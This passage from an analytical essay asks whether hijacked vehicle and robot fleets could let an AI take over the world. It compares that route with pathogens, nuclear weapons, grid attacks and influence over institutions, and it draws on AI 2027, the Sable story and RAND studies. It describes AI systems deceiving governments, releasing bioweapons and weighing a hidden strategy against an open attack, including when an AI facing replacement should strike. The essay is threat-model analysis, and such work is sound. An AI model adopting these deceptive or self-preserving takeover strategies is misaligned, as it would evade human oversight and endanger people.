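| Sable | Robots from an intermediary, then from factories | No | Before and after the disease | Replace workers | AI still wins |

None of these plots depends on hijacked cars or trucks. Turchin and Denkenberger come closest when they mention self-driving cars that hunt people, but only as an item in a list of dangers, not in a plot.

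### A full deletion test

The darker ending of *AI 2027* is a good plot to test because it describes the machines at each stage. It begins with Agent-5, an AI belonging to a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 has become a trusted adviser to much of the US government by giving good advice and playing office politics, so this stage has no machines to remove from the plot.

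In 2028 the United States and China each set up economic zones where AI plans the factories. Human workers build them, following instructions on their phones and glasses. By the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month, and both armies have new AI-designed weapons. Ordinary trucks presumably carry the materials, but their owners send them willingly. The governments want the robots and weapons, so the AIs don't need to steal machines.

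In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries. The AIs have secretly designed it to serve their own goals. This stage depends on deception and on chips that people install themselves, so removing hijacked vehicles from the story still changes nothing.

In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities and then triggers them, killing most people within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and submarine crews. By then robots and drones from the new zones are everywhere, so Consensus-1 doesn't need to hijack civilian machines such as a delivery company's drones, and no other part of the plot depends on hijacking them.

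Removing the new robots from the story as well weakens the takeover far more. Consensus-1 could perhaps still kill nearly everyone, but it would then have no workforce to run the power stations and chip plants.

The outcome is less clear if Consensus-1 has the robots but not the biological weapons. Suppose that robot production doubles every year from a million a month at the end of 2028. The factories would then make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, or about 61 million if production doubled every six months. If each robot could do the work of one soldier or police officer, either total would exceed the 18 million needed to occupy the whole world at the same ratio as the light occupation of Germany, but would fall well short of the 166 million needed for 20 per 1,000 people. Consensus-1 also has the military drones and the governments on its side, so it might well win anyway, but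 more slowly and with much more fighting.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the biological attack is far from certain to succeed if the defenders have powerful AI too. If he is right, the scenario loses its quickest way of killing people, but the robot economy that people built and handed over is still there. In the scenario, that economy's factories make a million robots a month, which would match Bank of America's forecast of world humanoid shipments for the whole of 2030 about every five weeks.

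A deletion test can show only whether a plot needs the machines. It would miss a fleet that might help without being necessary, for example by blocking roads while the AI does something more important. It also can't show whether a fleet would be enough on its own. Testing that means removing everything else from the plot and asking what the hijacked machines could do, using figures for deaths, duration and control. This would leave nothing of the darker ending of *AI 2027*, which has no hijacked machines in it.

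### Why writers choose these plots

Most of these stories were written by people who have thought about AI takeover for years, so their rare use of hijacked machines is some evidence that a real takeover would be unlikely to rely on them. But they choose plots partly because readers will follow and believe them, and those may not be the most likely ones.

AI in Context, a video channel run by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, made those choices explicit when it retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video and published a list of its main changes. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives simplicity as a reason for seven of the eight changes, and similarity to current AI for six. All eight concern how Sable thinks, learns or copies itself. For example, the book's Sable reasons in strings of numbers, while the video's reasons in words, as current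 models do. The channel says the changes are not a criticism of the book's realism, and there is no reason to doubt this. The changes show that a storyteller can alter a plot a good deal without having learned anything new about what is feasible.

A pathogen also suits a storyteller because it needs little explanation and can plausibly reach almost everyone. A writer who used cars would have to explain how the AI got into each make, why drivers couldn't stop and what happened to people who stayed at home. An attacker would face the same difficulties, so the absence of cars from these stories is still some evidence that they would be harder to use for a takeover.

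That absence is also less informative because writers who thought hijacked cars were a serious danger might still leave them out for fear of losing the reader. Karnofsky remarks that many people find the idea of AI going to war with humans comical, and killer cars sound even more like a film. Some people who discuss these stories say they prefer examples that don't remind readers of a film in which the humans win. A writer also needs only one workable method of takeover, so someone who has settled on a pathogen has no reason to add cars.

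These writers also did not reach their conclusions independently. Karnofsky's essay summarises Bostrom and thanks Shulman for discussing it with him. The workers in *AI 2027* who follow an AI's instructions through phones and glasses closely resemble those Shulman described two years earlier. The Sable video is another version of the same story, so it should not count as independent support.

As a rough calculation, suppose the probability that a seized fleet could take over the world starts at 50 per cent. Suppose also that 80 per cent of writers would choose another route if a fleet could do it, and 98 per cent would if it could not. Six independent stories that all use another route would multiply the odds by (0.80 ÷ 0.98)^6, or 0.30, and the probability would fall to 23 per cent. If the six stories reflect only two independent opinions, the multiplier is 0.67 and the probability falls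 only to 40 per cent. The inputs are guesses, but with any similar figures the stories are weaker evidence than direct estimates of what cars can do.

Careful preparation helps with some of these problems. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a scenario, and on comments from more than 100 people. The team wrote the story one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, then discarded it and started again. They still call their task "impossible" and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. With this method they can catch steps that make no sense to experts, but they can't estimate how often events would take this course, because there have been no AI takeovers to compare the story with.

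### The chess objection

Some people who expect AI to win think arguing about the plots of takeover stories misses the point. A person who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. Yudkowsky and Soares reason the same way about Sable, the AI in their story. According to SuperSummary, they say the story's details are speculative and only its ending is a prediction. Showing that one of Sable's tricks wouldn't work therefore does little to refute them.

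When Patel raised the same objection with Shulman, Shulman agreed that nobody can say which software flaws an AI would use or exactly what pathogen it would design. But he argued that people who understand chess can still say something about how strong players win, for example that they build up a better position before converting it into captures. He also argued that if an outcome is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to roughly outline how it might happen.

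This seems the better view, and it counts against hijacked cars. Writers have produced rough outlines for pathogens, robot armies and AI advisers who end up running governments. Nobody has produced an outline for the cars and trucks of 2026 that gets past the first few days. Shulman's rule isn't proof, since few people have tried very hard to write that story, and a cleverer AI could choose a better moment or combine a fleet with other attacks in a way nobody has considered.

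The objection also makes the prediction of defeat hard to test. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique of the book "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", according to 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* If the prediction stands however many plots fail, no failed plot can count against it. That is a serious problem for a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast false.

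The chess argument is less of a problem for a claim about cars, because people can measure what cars do. Stockfish wins within the rules of chess, and even if an AI drove a hijacked truck perfectly, the truck would still run out of fuel and be unable to climb stairs. The AI might escape those limits by designing better machines and getting someone to build them, but then it would no longer be relying on the hijacked ones. If the chess argument is convincing, it gives a reason to fear a much more intelligent opponent, but no reason to expect that opponent to use cars.

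## Comparing hijacked fleets with other routes to takeover

A seized fleet could be a weak method of takeover and still be the best one an AI has, so this section compares it with the alternatives. The main ones are pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on power and water, purpose-built armed drones, and power gained through people and institutions. Takeover by any of these routes would require a more capable AI than any that exists. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, though Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

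### Six tests

Half of the tests cover whether the harm reaches people who are indoors or in remote places, whether it spreads without further work by the attacker, and how long it lasts. The other half cover how much warning defenders get, how far the AI depends on human helpers, and how badly the attack damages the AI's own supplies of power, chips and repairs. The entries in the table are broad judgements and assume that the AI has no robot workforce.

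| Route | Reach | Spreads unaided | Persistence | Warning to defenders | Need for human helpers | Damage to the AI's own supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seized fleet | Poor | Malware can, machines can't | Hours or days of killing, perhaps months of lost transport | Little beforehand, then obvious within minutes | Low at first, high after a day | Moderate |
| Pathogen | Good, except for isolated communities | Yes | Months or years | Varies | High | Severe if many workers die |
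| Nuclear weapons | Wide but incomplete | Only through fallout and climate effects | Years | Minutes | High | Severe |
| Attack on power and water | Good in cities, poor where people have no grid | Partly, as one failure causes another | Days to months | Little beforehand | Low | Severe |
| Purpose-built armed drones | Moderate | No | As long as factories replace them | Long, if anyone notices the production | High | Low |
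| People and institutions | Nearly everywhere that governments reach | Partly, as officials pass on orders | Years | Little | Total | None |

Malware can copy itself from one machine to another, much as a pathogen spreads between people, but it can spread only to vulnerable machines. Each hijacked machine still has to get to its victims, whereas infected people carry a pathogen with them, including indoors.

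Compared with other routes to takeover, a hijacked fleet's main advantages are that it gives little warning and needs few human helpers, though these last only until the surprise is over. The cars are already on the streets, so nobody would see the attacker assembling a force, whereas a factory turning out millions of armed drones is hard to hide. An attacker seeking to use nuclear weapons would have to get past guards, crews and procedures, but an intruder who had found the right flaw could start a fleet attack without anyone's help.

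Warning also helps against pathogens, since people who know about an outbreak can avoid one another. RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how well physical protection would work against three catastrophic pathogens before vaccines were available, including one that spreads rapidly from person to person. People can protect themselves from a hijacked car much more easily, by staying upstairs.

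Attacks on power and water systems share some of the advantages of hijacking a fleet and may be getting easier. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarises a discussion in which participants thought that even AI systems that can act alone only briefly could speed up cyberattacks and make sophisticated ones cheaper. That would also help someone hijacking cars. An attack on the grid could harm far more people than a fleet could, but it would also cut off the AI's own electricity. Data centres have backup generators, but these need fuel deliveries. In an overview of how people might misuse very powerful AI, Samuel Martin treats cascading infrastructure failure as a way for civilisation to decay, separate from an AI takeover.

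Martin has another category, totalitarianism, for cases in which AI helps a bad set of values gain absolute control over most or all of humanity. The ruler could be a person. Unlike a hijacked fleet, an AI working through institutions depends on people for everything, but can reach into every town and keep its power supply intact.

Adding up each route's good and bad entries would be misleading, because the importance of each test depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to kill everyone needs reach and spread most, and a fleet is poor at both. An attacker who wants to keep control needs the attack to last and the AI's supplies to survive. A fleet would damage those supplies less than a nuclear war would, but its attack can't last. Frightening a country for a day with little preparation is probably the only goal for which a fleet is the best of the six routes.

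### The RAND extinction study

The RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) examines three possible routes to extinction in detail. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that the team set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

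The word "conclusively" sets a high bar. The team could fail to disprove the hypothesis even if a serious threat remained possible, which is roughly what happened with pathogens.

On nuclear war, they considered governments giving AI a part in launch decisions, an AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and an AI taking control of the weapons without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Vermeer says that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, because there are so many people and they are so widely scattered.

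Pathogens worried the team more. One that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. He considers an even deadlier pathogen possible in principle. The main obstacle to extinction would then be communities that had isolated themselves, which an AI would have to reach in some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not tell whether extinction was likely but "cannot rule out the possibility".

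The remaining scenario was malicious geoengineering, in which someone makes a few hundred million tonnes of certain very powerful greenhouse gases, enough to leave the earth uninhabitable. They would have to do this without the rest of the world stopping them. The team called the scenario a true extinction threat, but found it unclear how an AI would play a key role.

In all three scenarios, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

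- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

The study's reasoning applies to hijacked fleets, even though none of the three scenarios is an attack by seized cars, drones or robots. The Sociable's summary mentions drones only as a possible tool in the pathogen scenario. If all the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, an attack with hijacked cars would leave far more. A fleet would also give an AI only part of one item on the list, control of physical systems. It would not keep the AI running without people, and an open attack would make it much harder to persuade anyone to help.

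### Control first, killing later

Critics of the study reply that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone at once. Conquerors rarely kill all the people they want to rule. They show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. An AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed, so the difficulty of killing eight billion people in one attack doesn't determine how dangerous AI is.

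The critics cite the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. The same share of the American population would be about 43,000, and at Consumer Watchdog's higher rate, an attack on 50 million cars would kill 50,000 people. On this comparison, a very large seized fleet could kill enough people to force a surrender.

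But the share of people killed is a poor guide to whether a country surrenders. American road crashes kill nearly as large a share of the population every year as the bombing of Rotterdam did. The German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941 killed about 43,000 civilians, roughly seven times the Rotterdam share, and Britain kept fighting. The Dutch surrendered with a German army inside their country and under threat of more bombing, and the Germans then governed largely through the existing Dutch civil service. An AI that had crashed a fleet of hijacked cars would not have an occupying army or a civil service to govern through.

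The critics are right that extinction could follow a loss of control. This weakens the sceptical case about fleets, because hijacked cars might help an AI gain power even if they can't kill ten million people.

Cars that hunt pedestrians and robots that attack their owners would kill people, but killing may not give an AI control. If an AI would need control to win, people who fear hijacked fleets have to show that the machines could make people obey for years, and the world has far too few suitable robots for that. The critics' argument makes quiet influence over governments look more dangerous than hijacked cars.

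The critics also object that a superior intelligence need not limit itself to the three methods the RAND team chose. The objection is fair, so the absence of fleets from those scenarios is not evidence that fleets are harmless.

### Fleets as an addition to another attack

Hijacked machines could still make another attack worse. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinated attack on critical infrastructure in which autonomous vehicles also block the roads that emergency services need. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues worry most about future robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run a very capable AI.

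In their table of threats, "catastrophic" means general warfare only for hostile states. For organised groups, it means "multiple mass-casualty events", which could amount to a few hundred deaths.

Maas and colleagues distinguish between military AI as a catastrophic risk itself and as a contributor to other risks, such as nuclear war. The same distinction is useful for hijacked fleets, although an additional attack can kill more people without changing who ends up in control.

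Suppose that a blackout becomes irreversible after 30 days, and that hijacked vehicles delay the repair crews by three days. If the repairs would have taken 10 days, they now take 13, and more people die, but the power comes back. If the repairs would have taken 60 days, the country would have lost its grid anyway. The hijacking causes the loss of the grid only if the repairs would have taken between 27 and 30 days. If every repair time from zero to 60 days is equally likely, the chance of that is 5 per cent.

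These figures are invented, but a short delay can decide the outcome only when the race is already close. Three days seems longer than the vehicles of 2026 could delay a response, since crews could clear many blocked streets within hours. The blackout would also weaken the fleet, because electric cars couldn't recharge.

Vermeer and colleagues raise the possibility that if robots have taken over much of the repair work by the time of an attack, there may be too few trained people to do it by hand. The country would then need the hijacked machines for its recovery, which could lengthen the delay. With a delay of 15 days instead of three, the chance in the example rises to 25 per cent. This is the most convincing way for a fleet to change an outcome, and it depends on how many skilled workers a country keeps after it automates.

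A hijacked fleet would add much less to a pathogen attack. Lost transport would slow the delivery of medicine and protective equipment, which could kill many people. But people afraid of the roads would travel less and infect fewer others. The RAND extinction team noted that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so that each would not need to be as lethal. In their pathogen scenario, however, the survivors are in isolated communities with few cars to hijack.

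If hijacked vehicles blocked roads during a nuclear war, they could trap people trying to leave a city or reach a hospital. Many more people might die as a result, but the war would already have determined whether governments survived.

### What an AI would lose by revealing itself

A fleet attack shows everyone that something hostile controls the machines, so an AI that had been quietly gaining influence would lose much of it. According to Axios, an AI would have to get better at hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things, before it could threaten humanity. An AI that attacked openly would give up the benefit of the first two.

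A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *w* be the AI's chance of eventually gaining control if it stays hidden, *a* the chance that a fleet attack succeeds, and *r* the chance of succeeding later if the attack fails. Attacking gives the AI a better chance than waiting only if:

a + (1 − a) × r > w

If *w* is 30 per cent and *r* is 5 per cent, the fleet attack needs a more than 26 per cent chance of success. Nothing about the cars and robots of 2026 suggests a chance close to that.

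RAND has also run exercises to explore how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking over factories.

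In all four exercises, the players wanted to shut down the affected machines and disconnect critical infrastructure. Once they knew an AI was responsible, they also wanted to work with China and looked for ways to attack the AI, from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. An AI that revealed itself would therefore face governments that had set aside some of their rivalries.

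The players were less sure that they could carry out a shutdown. They judged the US government's ability to do so as poor, and many thought that an AI as widespread as the one in the story might be nearly impossible to stop. Vermeer and colleagues suggest requiring mobile robots to have receivers for a safe remote shutdown, which would make a fleet attack easier to end, and to accept software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, which would make an attack harder to start.

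The exercises also showed how an AI might attack without immediately revealing itself. For the first week of the scenario, the players did not know who was responsible. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted measures that would have made cooperation against an AI very difficult. In every exercise, at least some players also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. An AI that the government trusted could therefore gain influence from an attack that officials blamed on someone else.

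This is a more serious possibility than a direct victory by the machines, but the exercises are weak evidence for it. The designers chose the attack and the number of deaths, and the players had only two hours to respond. In a real case, investigators could examine the hijacked machines and their makers' servers, so the AI would risk being discovered. The AI could also create a false crisis by hacking something less conspicuous than a fleet of cars.

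Some attackers would have less reason to hold back. If an AI expected its developers to replace it soon, it might have only a 6 per cent chance of succeeding by waiting. In the calculation above, a fleet attack would then need little more than a 1 per cent chance of success to be worth trying. A reckless AI might misjudge its chances, and a government or terrorist group using an AI might not care whether the AI survived.
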